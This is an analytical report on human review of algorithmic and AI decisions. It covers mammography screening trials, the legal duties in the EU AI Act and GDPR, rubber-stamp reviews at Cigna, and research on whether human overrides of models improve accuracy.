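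The team must select audit cases at random. If reviewers pick cases that look strange, they may find more errors, but nobody can work out how many remain. Reviewers should not be able to tell which cases belong to the audit, as in blind adjudication. The team can sample cases where errors are expensive at a higher rate if it reweights the results to correct for this.

Precision depends more on the number of audited cases than on their share of the total. A sample of 300 gives almost the same precision for 900,000 claims as for 90,000, so a rule such as "audit 5%" can select too many cases in a large system and far too few in a small one.

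### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence on choosing cases by risk comes from breast cancer screening. In European programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram, although only a few women in a thousand have cancer. The Swedish MASAI trial used an AI system to decide which mammograms needed a second radiologist. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report the trial's design and detection results in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*.

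Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to standard double reading or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists saw the score from the start but were told to turn on the program's marks for suspicious areas only after reading the images themselves. For the roughly 1% of examinations with the very highest scores, they were told to recall the woman for further tests unless the finding was obviously false. The 342 examinations that the software failed to analyse went through standard reading.

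The score ranks examinations and is not a probability of cancer. The vendor meant each value to cover about a tenth of examinations, but in the trial only 7.2% received a 10. A new version can shift the scores again. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of a commercial program and found that the share of screen-detected cancers with the top score rose from 87.1% to 93.5%. A hospital that kept its routing rule after such an update would send a different set of cases to the second reader.

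The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (The Lancet, January 2026).

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
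|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening in the AI group detected 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings, and produced almost the same number of false alarms. This is strong evidence because the trial was large and randomised, and public bodies and a cancer charity funded it.

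The interval-cancer result is weaker than some accounts suggest. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), which carries the journal's press release, reports that AI support "reduces" later diagnoses by 12%. The confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so the trial did not establish a reduction. The upper limit is just under the 20% margin chosen in advance, so any increase is probably smaller than that margin. An 18% increase would mean about three more interval cancers per 10,000 women.

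The AI group had 76 more cancers detected at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the additional cancers would probably not have been diagnosed within two years without AI. Standard screening might have found some of them in the next round, when they would have been larger, but others might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest grade of in situ cancer, the kind most likely to be harmless, which is reassuring. But Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?* that none of the trial's three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

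### The German safety net

Germany's PRAIM study used AI to choose cases for a second look after a radiologist had judged them. It followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023 (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). Two radiologists read every examination, and each could choose to use an AI-supported viewer from the company Vara. An examination was in the AI group if at least one of them used it.

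The program marked 59% of the examinations in the AI group as "normal". It also had an alert called the safety net. The radiologist first read the images without further help. If she found nothing suspicious but the program had rated the examination highly suspicious, the alert showed her the location of the finding, and she could change her assessment or keep it.

| Step, AI group of 260,739 women | Examinations |
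|---|---|
| Program's score passed the safety-net threshold | 3,959 |
| Alert appeared because the radiologist had found nothing suspicious | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled | 541 |
| Cancer diagnosed | 204 |

About one alert in eleven led to a cancer diagnosis, a high yield in a population where six women in a thousand have a detected cancer. Radiologists spent a median of 99 seconds on the examinations that triggered these safety-net alerts, compared with 16 seconds on those marked normal, so a deployer applying the review rule should not assume that every case takes the same time to review.

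Some of the 204 cancers would probably have been found without the alerts, although Eisemann and colleagues write that they would have been missed. A second radiologist also read each examination, and one suspicious reading was enough to send it to a consensus conference. On the other hand, radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts, and only later follow-up can show how many of those women had cancer.

After adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6%, with a similar recall rate. The unadjusted rates were much closer, at 6.4 and 6.0. The adjustment was necessary because some radiologists used the AI viewer to read the examinations marked normal and then switched to their usual software for the rest, which put more of the cancers in the control group. The team learned of this during the study and had to change its analysis plan.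 The new method gives most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to end up in either group. The method is sensible and the result held up in several checks, but it is less convincing than random assignment. Some members of the team also worked for Vara.

### Removing a reader

MASAI supports replacing the second radiologist with this kind of AI support for most examinations. It doesn't show that the routing caused the gain in detection, because the radiologists also had the risk scores, the marks and the instruction to recall the highest-risk women. The single readings may have missed some cancers that a second reader would have found, while these other aids more than made up for the loss. A hospital that copied the routing without the marks could not expect the same result.

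At least one radiologist still read every examination in the trial, and in the press release carried by ecancer, Gommers says that the study "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI". The radiologists were instructed to recall the women to whom the program gave the very highest scores, but they recalled only 38.9% of them. Recalling all of them would have caused many more false alarms.

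Radiologists in PRAIM still read every examination, but the study's data allow a rough estimate of what would happen if no one read the examinations marked normal. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 such examinations. They also recalled 1,885 women who did not have cancer, about 94 for each cancer found. At the average of 39 seconds per reading, two radiologists would together have spent around 170 hours for each cancer found. Under the review rule, the error probability is very small, the loss is very large and wrongful overrides are common, so it is not obvious that the readings are worthwhile. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that without these readings the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, with 15% fewer recalls.

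This calculation probably makes skipping those readings look safer than it is. Radiologists in the control group found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the program had classed as normal, nearly twice the rate in the AI group. The difference could be due to chance or to how radiologists chose their software. But the label "normal" could also have made radiologists in the AI group look less carefully, in which case their count of 20 cancers is too low. Neither count includes cancers that the program and both radiologists missed. Those would appear only as interval cancers in the follow-up that the team planned after two to three years.

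Inside Precision Medicine quotes Katalinic, one of the study's leaders, as suggesting that AI could replace at least one of the two readers, though perhaps only for mammograms marked normal. MASAI's results make that limited replacement plausible, as do those of another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD. According to Eisemann and colleagues, one radiologist plus AI in ScreenTrustCAD detected 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with 4% fewer recalls. But as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains, two radiologists and the AI assessed the examinations, so the study did not test how a radiologist reads when no colleague will check the same images.

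A programme that relies on one reader also depends more on that person's skill. In MASAI, 14 of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience of reading screening mammograms, and all the images came from one make of machine. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have already begun to introduce the method. Regions with less experienced radiologists or different equipment would be wise to keep double reading for a random share of the low-risk examinations, at least until they have their own interval-cancer figures.

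## Giving reviewers the authority and means to override

A review can correct an error only if the reviewer can change the result. That depends partly on her skill, but also on what the deployer lets her do, what she can see and how much time she has.

### What a reviewer can do

Suppose a health insurer uses a program that recommends whether to pay for scans, and a doctor reviews its recommendations.

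| Action | In the example | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The doctor confirms a refusal | Enough time and information to have noticed an error |
| Edit | She approves one of the two scans requested | A form that allows a partial decision |
| Replace | She pays for a scan the program would refuse | Permission to decide against the program |
| Escalate | She passes the case to a heart specialist | A specialist with time to take it, and a rule for what happens meanwhile |
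| Reverse after the fact | She pays a claim that was refused last week | A record of the decision and a way to undo its effects |
| Stop the system | She suspends the program for one type of scan | Authority over the system, and staff to take over its cases |

Deployers often forget to set a rule for what happens while an escalated case waits for review. If a refusal stands while the case waits three weeks for a specialist, the patient has in effect been refused. Stopping an agent halfway through a task raises further problems because it may leave some changes unfinished.

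### What reviewers need

All of these actions depend on information that does not come from the model. A wrongful arrest in Detroit shows how a check can look independent when it is not. In January 2020 police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches, after facial recognition software matched his driver's licence photo to a security video. Before the arrest, a security contractor had picked his photo out of a line-up. But she had only watched the same video, not seen the theft itself, and the software had selected the photo because it resembled the man in the video. When the city settled Williams's lawsuit in 2024, it agreed not to make arrests based only on a match, or on a line-up that directly follows one.

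If the insurer gives the doctor 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day, she has 72 seconds for each. If reading a patient's file takes five minutes, she can read at most 96 a day. For every file to be read, the insurer has to hire more doctors or send fewer cases to review.

The reviewer must also be competent to make the decision without the program. An eye doctor may be unable to judge whether a heart scan should have been refused, however carefully she reads the file. The reviewer should know which mistakes the program tends to make.

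Reviewers can have permission to override a system but find it difficult to use. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a program scores reports of child neglect to help staff decide which ones to investigate. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) quotes the county's assurance that supervisors have "full discretion" over these decisions, but also cites the county as requiring a written justification and a supervisor's approval for overrides. Such a rule may prevent careless overrides, but it also makes disagreeing with the program more work than agreeing.

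Finally, reviewers must be able to disagree without being punished. In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, the consultant Dan Leiva says that if there is a penalty, "no one's going to push the red button". The penalty can be unintentional. If accepting a recommendation takes one minute, overriding it takes ten, and the doctor is expected to finish 200 cases in a 480-minute day, she has time for only 31 overrides. If the program is wrong in 40 cases, she cannot correct them all and still meet her target. The insurer can solve this by giving more credit for an override than for an acceptance. It can also require written reasons for a random share of acceptances, so that agreeing is not always the quickest choice.

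### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes some of these preconditions legal duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education and access to essential services. It divides the duties between the provider, who develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, who uses it.

According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, high-risk systems must be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (paragraph 1). Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse (paragraph 2). The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both (paragraph 3).

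Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

| Point | What the overseer must be able to do | What the article leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | How anyone tests this understanding |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Whether awareness is enough to prevent it |
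| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Whether the explanations offered actually help |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | What happens to an employee who does so often |
| (e) | Intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure | Who takes over its cases |

Point (b) is the weakest. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to check the machine. A provider could satisfy point (b) with a warning in the manual and change very little.

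Paragraph 5 is stricter, but it covers only systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it. No other part of the article expressly requires separate checks. EU or national law can waive the two-person requirement as disproportionate for police, migration, border control and asylum authorities, whose mistakes can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

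### Article 26

Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. The most important for reviewers is paragraph 2, which, in the European Commission's *Article 26*, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The other paragraphs add the following duties:

- **Instructions (1 and 3):** The deployer must use the system according to the provider's instructions, but remains free to organise its own staff and resources.
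- **Input data (4):** If the deployer controls the input data, it must make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative.
- **Monitoring (5):** If the deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. It must report serious incidents immediately.
- **Logs (6):** The deployer must keep the system's automatic logs for a suitable period of at least six months.
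- **Notice (7 and 11):** Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using such a system at work. Deployers must also inform people when the system makes or assists decisions about them.
- **Administration (8, 9 and 12):** Public authorities must check that the system is registered. Deployers must use the provider's information in any data protection assessment they owe, and cooperate with regulators.
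- **Police searches (10):** Police who use remote identification on recordings to search for a suspect need authorisation within 48 hours, with an exception for first identifying a possible suspect. They may not take a decision that harms someone legally on the basis of the output alone.

Neither article mentions time per case or protection from punishment. A regulator could read both into "necessary support" and "authority", but a deployer could reply that paragraph 3 leaves staffing to the deployer. The six-month minimum for logs is also short. The model at Amsterdam UMC predicts events up to two years ahead, so a hospital that deleted its logs after six months could not check whether its doctors had been right to disagree. The automatic logs may not record the reviewer's reasons, so a deployer should store those separately.

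A ban on acting "solely" on an output may achieve little. The police rule, for example, would forbid an arrest based on a match alone, but the Detroit police could have pointed to their line-up as further evidence.

### When the duties apply

As of December 2026, neither article applies yet. Both were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products covered by EU safety law.

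Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a system already in use when the rules start to apply is covered only if its design later changes significantly. A company that introduces a hiring program in November 2027 and never redesigns it would not have to meet these duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design never changes.

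The Omnibus did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26, but it changed some related rules. The amendments reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) allow the Commission to limit Article 14 for certain products whose own safety laws offer equal protection. They also weaken the general duty to train staff in AI. Organisations must take measures to support their staff's knowledge, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The stricter requirement for competent overseers of high-risk systems remains, and the Commission is to publish guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26.

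### GDPR Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already applies. As Green quotes it, Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

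Under 2018 guidance from European data protection authorities, a company cannot avoid Article 22 by having a clerk click "confirm" on every decision, because human involvement must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The right to demand human review after a decision is also weaker protection than review beforehand. As Green points out, people must know that they have the right, and the harm may have happened by the time anyone reconsiders the decision.

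In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on another way around the article, in which one company calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a bank a score estimating how likely a loan applicant was to repay, and the bank refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied information and that the bank had made the decision. The Court ruled (case C-634/21) that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a contract. Otherwise the applicant would have had nobody to question, because the agency would deny making a decision and the bank did not know how the score had been calculated.

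Whether Article 22 applies therefore depends on how far the score determines the result, even when a bank employee signs the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led the bank to refuse the loan. A lender can check this in its own records by counting how many applicants with poor scores its staff approved. If they approved 3 out of 1,000, the lender would need strong evidence to claim that they weigh each case individually. The Commission has also proposed amendments to the GDPR, but they had not become law by August 2026.

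### Examples from US states

Several American states have written rules for particular decisions, and some specify what the reviewer must do. A 2020 Washington State law requires "meaningful human review" when state and local agencies use facial recognition for important decisions. It defines this as review by people who have been trained and have the authority to alter the decision, although Green writes that none of the policies he surveyed defines meaningful oversight. The law's definition is thin, because a trained official with that authority could still approve a match after glancing at it.

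California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, goes further for health insurance. A software tool may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or other professional competent in the clinical issue may do so, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history, which give the reviewer information independent of the tool.

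Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to individually review each denial based on medical necessity. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. "Individually" is the most useful word in the statute because it should rule out signing denials in batches. But the statute sets no minimum review time, so an insurer could technically comply by opening each file for a moment.

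### Reviews of 1.2 seconds

The best-known case of nominal review, in which a person formally approves decisions without examining them, comes from the American insurer Cigna. In March 2023 Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong reported for ProPublica on Cigna's PxDx system, which checked whether the company accepted the test or procedure on a claim for the patient's diagnosis. If it did not, the claim went to a company doctor to be refused. According to internal documents, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said he and his colleagues signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files.

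At that speed, 300,000 reviews take 100 hours. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 78 doctors working full-time for the two months. Someone could therefore have spotted the problem from the company's staffing, without studying the doctors' behaviour.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine, low-cost tests, that the check happens after treatment and so doesn't deny anyone care, and that the system does not use AI. The last point seems fair, since matching codes against a list takes only simple software, but a more advanced program would have the same problem. The point about care is also correct, but it leaves out that a patient whose insurer won't pay may still receive the bill. Neither point is evidence that a doctor considered the individual claims.

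A short review can still be meaningful. An experienced radiologist can learn a lot from a mammogram in 16 seconds, the median for examinations marked normal in the German study, but nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. A deployer should therefore estimate the shortest time a competent person would need to examine the necessary evidence, and investigate reviews that take less. It should also log whether the reviewer opened the file. Even when there is enough time, fatigue and misplaced trust can lead reviewers to approve outputs without properly checking them.

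### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green argues that laws requiring human oversight can fail and can also do harm. He examined 41 policy documents on government algorithms from around the world and found two flaws in them. Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven require "meaningful" human involvement.

One problem is that people are bad at overseeing algorithms. He cites evidence that London police believed about three times as many facial recognition matches as were correct, and that American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants. Experiments have also found that explanations can increase people's trust in wrong answers. He sees a contradiction in the task, because agencies adopt an algorithm because it is more accurate than their staff and then ask the same staff to find its mistakes.

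The other flaw follows from this, because people who believe that a human will catch the errors accept systems they would otherwise reject. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court in 2016 allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided they used their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so a score that isn't allowed to change any is useless. This is a strong objection to the Court's reasoning in that case, but it does not show that using a score with discretion is always contradictory, because a judge can give the score some weight in close cases and ignore it in others.

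He adds that better oversight would not fix a system that is unjust even when accurate, such as a surveillance tool that violates rights, and might make the system harder to oppose.

Green does not want to remove the human and let the algorithm decide. He proposes "institutional oversight", which begins with a written justification from the agency. The agency must first rule out uses that violate fundamental rights. It then considers how much individual judgement the decision needs and how far careful testing shows that the algorithm can be trusted:

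| | Little individual judgement needed | Much individual judgement needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm used where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm used where research shows a benefit |

Under Green's proposal, an agency that wants people to work with an algorithm must show that the combination works before adopting it. He suggests cheap online experiments with members of the public, followed by laboratory tests with the professionals who would use the system. The public or an elected body then approves or rejects the plan. He cites Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval for surveillance technology. After adoption, the agency continues to monitor how staff use the algorithm.

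### Replies to Green

Some later writers accept much of Green's evidence but think that better design can make oversight work. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz and colleagues argue that an effective overseer needs power to affect the outcome, adequate knowledge, self-control and suitable intentions. On this view, poor results may come from arrangements that lacked one of these conditions. Laux, in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2024), assumes that overseers will be fallible and proposes checks on them, such as collective decisions and limited terms. Laux's position is close to Green's, since both move the burden from the individual to the institution.

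Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly ambitious goals for human oversight: taking over when the system fails, detecting its individual errors, and working with it so well that person and system together outperform either one alone. Most of Green's evidence concerns the last two, so it is a weaker argument against having a person take over when a system stops or reports that it cannot handle a case.

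Where evidence for combining people with a model is lacking, Green would usually leave the decision to people alone, but their unaided decisions may be poor too. In the bail study by Kleinberg and colleagues, New York's judges released many defendants whom the model had correctly identified as likely to miss court. Green's default requires proof only for the new arrangement and exempts the old one from the same scrutiny. He could answer that a person can weigh circumstances that no prediction includes, which is a good reason to keep people in charge of sentencing but a weaker one for routine paperwork.

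His central demand is still justified despite these replies, because testing a model alone cannot show how well people will supervise it, and a deployer can test the two together at a reasonable cost. The Swedish mammography trial did this by comparing radiologists who used the program with radiologists who did not. Laboratory tests cost less and can come first, but their participants do not have a full day's caseload or a manager waiting for results. An agency should therefore repeat the test during the advice stage, showing the program's answers to some staff and not to others. It should also measure separately whether the staff's overrides are correct.

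### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system causes harm, people often blame the person supervising it. Madeleine Clare Elish named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the technology and the organisations behind it, even if the operator had little control over what happened.

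The aftermath of the Detroit arrest fits this description. Green recounts that the three companies behind the facial recognition system blamed the police officers who had used it. The police chief called the case "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and said facial recognition had not failed. The department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief himself had said the software was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

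The officers were partly at fault, because they could have looked for a real witness or checked where Williams had been at the time. Elish's idea still applies to an operator who is partly at fault, as long as the blame exceeds the operator's share of control. In Detroit, the detective controlled one investigation, while the chief and the vendors influenced all of them.

The AI Act partly avoids this problem because Articles 14 and 26 impose duties on providers and deployers instead of individual reviewers, but they do not stop an employer from disciplining a reviewer after an accident. Leiva recommends naming a person responsible for each decision. This is reasonable if that person can also reject the decision, but otherwise the deployer has only chosen in advance whom to blame. Gaube and colleagues warn of the same danger when people have "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent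 harm".

A deployer can reduce the risk by recording who chose the system, who set its threshold and who decided how many cases each reviewer handles. After an error, investigators should establish whether the reviewer had independent information, enough time, the right training, permission to override and no reason to fear doing so. If the insurer's doctor had 72 seconds for a file that takes five minutes to read, the manager who set her caseload should be held responsible for the missed error before she is.

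## Checking whether overrides improve decisions

Letting reviewers override a model improves accuracy only if they correct more errors than they introduce. Suppose a model is right on 950 of 1,000 cases and a reviewer checks them all. She corrects 30 of its 50 errors but changes 38 correct answers to wrong ones. The final answers are right in 950 + 30 − 38 = 942 cases, so the review has lowered accuracy from 95.0% to 94.2%.

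This reviewer catches 60% of the model's errors and leaves 96% of its correct answers alone. She still lowers accuracy because the model gives 19 correct answers for every wrong one, so her mistaken overrides outnumber her corrections. If the model had been wrong on 100 of the 1,000 cases, she would have corrected 60 errors and spoiled 36 correct answers, raising accuracy from 90.0% to 92.4%. A reviewer who improves decisions can therefore start to make them worse when a more accurate model is deployed.

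### The break-even precision

Of her 68 overrides, 30 were right, which is an override precision of 44%. Whether that is good enough depends on what the errors cost. Let *q* be the override precision, *B* the loss that a right override averts and *H* the loss that a wrong one causes. The average gain from an override is *qB* − (1 − *q*)*H*, which is positive when

*q* > *H* / (*B* + *H*)

If all errors cost the same, the break-even precision is 50%, and the reviewer is below it. But errors often differ in cost. Suppose the cases are requests for medical scans, where a wrongful refusal costs $900 and a wrongful approval costs $300. When the reviewer overrides a refusal, a correct override saves $900 and a wrong one loses $300, so she needs to be right only 25% of the time. When she overrides an approval, the amounts are reversed, so she needs to be right 75% of the time. If her precision is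 44% in both directions, she should keep overriding refusals but not approvals. Deployers should therefore calculate precision separately for each direction. The formula also leaves out the reviewer's time, which the deployer pays for whether or not she overrides anything.

To measure precision, someone has to establish who was right, from outcomes or by blind adjudication. It also takes many overrides. With 30 right out of 68, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 32% to 57%, so the reviewer's precision could still be above 50%. If her true precision is 44%, showing reliably that it is below 50% would take about 560 overrides, or more than 8,000 cases at her override rate.

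### Bail judges

The most thorough field study of overrides, by Angelova and colleagues, examined 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court and of being arrested again. It recommended detention for the 16% of defendants with the highest score for a new arrest, and release for the rest. The judges overrode 12% of the release recommendations and 54% of the detention recommendations, or 18% overall.

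Evaluators can't simply count how many overrides were right or wrong. If a judge jails a defendant the algorithm would have released, no one can observe whether that defendant would have missed court. This is called the selective labels problem. A judge may also override the algorithm because she wants to release more people than its designers did, which reflects a difference in policy rather than skill.

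Angelova and colleagues dealt with the second problem by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of them miss court or are arrested again. If releasing the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores would have led to only 14 such cases, the judge's choices added two. A judge who followed the algorithm's ranking but used a different risk cutoff would add none.

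The researchers estimated the missing outcomes for jailed defendants from the results of more lenient judges, who heard similar cases. Without these estimates, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on what one assumed about those defendants.

The researchers use it to estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it and 10% did better. On average, overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better if they had chosen their overrides at random.

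The study assumes that the judges were trying only to prevent misconduct. That is reasonable in this city, where the law lets them consider only that risk, and the results were similar for different kinds of misconduct and different groups of defendants. But the study covers only one city. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in criminal courts, finds high override rates and limited evidence on when overrides improve decisions. It also cites a review of six pretrial tools whose AUROC ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. Tools like these are far from perfect, so most of the judges in the single-city study did worse than a fairly weak tool.

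### Retail experiments

Unlike a court, a shop can block some overrides at random and measure the effect. In Kesavan and Kushwaha's *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (2020), a car parts retailer tested the effect of letting its merchants overrule a data-driven tool. Their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average, but increased it for products whose sales were still growing. The losses came from mature and declining products. This is likely because new parts have short sales histories, so merchants can know things about them that are not yet in the data. If the retailer had looked only at the average, it might have abolished all overrides and lost the useful ones.

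*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes two bigger experiments run by Zalando, a large European online fashion shop. An algorithm sets a discount for each item in each country, and managers who specialise in one type of clothing can replace it with a larger one. During the period studied, these overrides affected about 7% of prices and 15% of revenue. The managers know about trends that the algorithm misses, but they apply the same discount in every country, even where an item would sell well without it.

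Before the experiments, the researchers ranked the overrides by the predicted profit margin at the manager's price relative to that at the algorithm's price. The first experiment covered only the lower half of this ranking. It included about 33,000 products in 12 countries and lasted 15 days. The second covered the whole ranking in eight countries and lasted 13 days.

| Overrides that Zalando blocked | Price | Sales | Profit |
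|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, lower half of the ranking | +30% | −65% | +237% |
| Second experiment, all overrides | +14% | −39% | −13%, not significant |
| Second experiment, lower half | +14% | −27% | +10%, not significant |
| Second experiment, upper half | +14% | −50% | −32% |

Blocking every override had no clear effect on profit from the articles that managers wanted to discount, but this average combined a useful half of the overrides with a doubtful half. Blocking the better-ranked overrides reduced profit from these articles by about a third, so the managers who made them were adding something that the algorithm lacked.

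The 237% figure is large partly because its base was small, since with the discounts in place one half of these articles would have made a profit and the other half a loss. Huelden and colleagues attribute the weaker result for the lower half in the second experiment to a lack of statistical power. That can't be the whole explanation, because the 95% confidence interval for that result runs from about −9% to +30%, far below 237%. The experiments were also too short to show what happened to the unsold clothes, which may have needed even deeper discounts at the end of the season.

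The ranking is the most useful result for other deployers, because it sorted good overrides from bad ones before they took effect. A company could apply the best-ranked overrides at once and ask for a second opinion on the rest. However, the ranking relies on the algorithm's own forecasts, so when a manager has noticed a trend that the forecasts miss, her override will rank low even though it is the kind that helps most. To keep checking the ranking, the company should apply a random share of the low-ranked overrides anyway and measure their results.

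### Child-welfare screeners and a faulty score

A software fault in Allegheny County gave researchers a rare chance to see how staff respond when a model is wrong. The county's program scores reports of child neglect from 1 to 20 to help call workers decide which ones to investigate. After its launch in August 2016, faulty database queries sometimes returned zeros for facts about the family, so workers saw the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova used data on 11,802 reports to compare recalculated scores with the scores workers had seen and the decisions they had made.

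The workers used the program but did not follow it blindly. Among reports that the corrected program would have marked for mandatory investigation, the share they sent for investigation rose from 58% before the launch to 71% afterwards. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15 that should have been higher, they sent almost 60% of the reports for investigation, compared with around 30% of the other reports with the same displayed score. These decisions look sound in hindsight, because after the visit social workers offered services in more than half of the underestimated cases they investigated, but in only 15% of the others.

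The workers had more trouble with scores that were too high. They needed a supervisor's approval to turn down a report marked as mandatory. They sent 66% of all such reports for investigation, and still sent 57% of those that the program had marked by mistake. At lower scores, there was no clear sign that they corrected overestimates. By contrast, a study of miscalculated sentencing recommendations in Maryland, which De-Arteaga and colleagues cite, found that judges tended to accept recommendations for violent offences that were too lenient by mistake but to discount those that were too harsh. A deployer should therefore not assume that people who catch errors in one direction will catch them in the other.

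The corrected score is only what the program would have predicted with the right data, so it does not show which children were in danger. The workers may also never have noticed that a score was wrong. They had heard the caller and could open the county's records, and because the corrected score largely summarized those records, anyone who relied on them would have come closer to it than to the faulty score. This makes little difference to the county, because the errors lost some of their effect either way. But it suggests that the workers' separate source of information protected against the errors more than any skill at spotting bad scores did.

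De-Arteaga and colleagues think it also helped that the workers had learned the job before the program existed. If so, the protection may fade as new staff arrive who have never screened a call without a score.

### Meta-analyses of people working with AI

Laboratory experiments cover many more tasks than these field studies, which come from a few workplaces. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments that tested people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person saw the AI's answer and then made the final decision, so the results depend largely on how well people choose when to override.

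The analysis uses Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations so studies with different scales can be compared. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

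The result depended heavily on who was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding people made the results worse than the AI's alone (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments illustrates this well because the AI was right 73% of the time in both tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
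| Classifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

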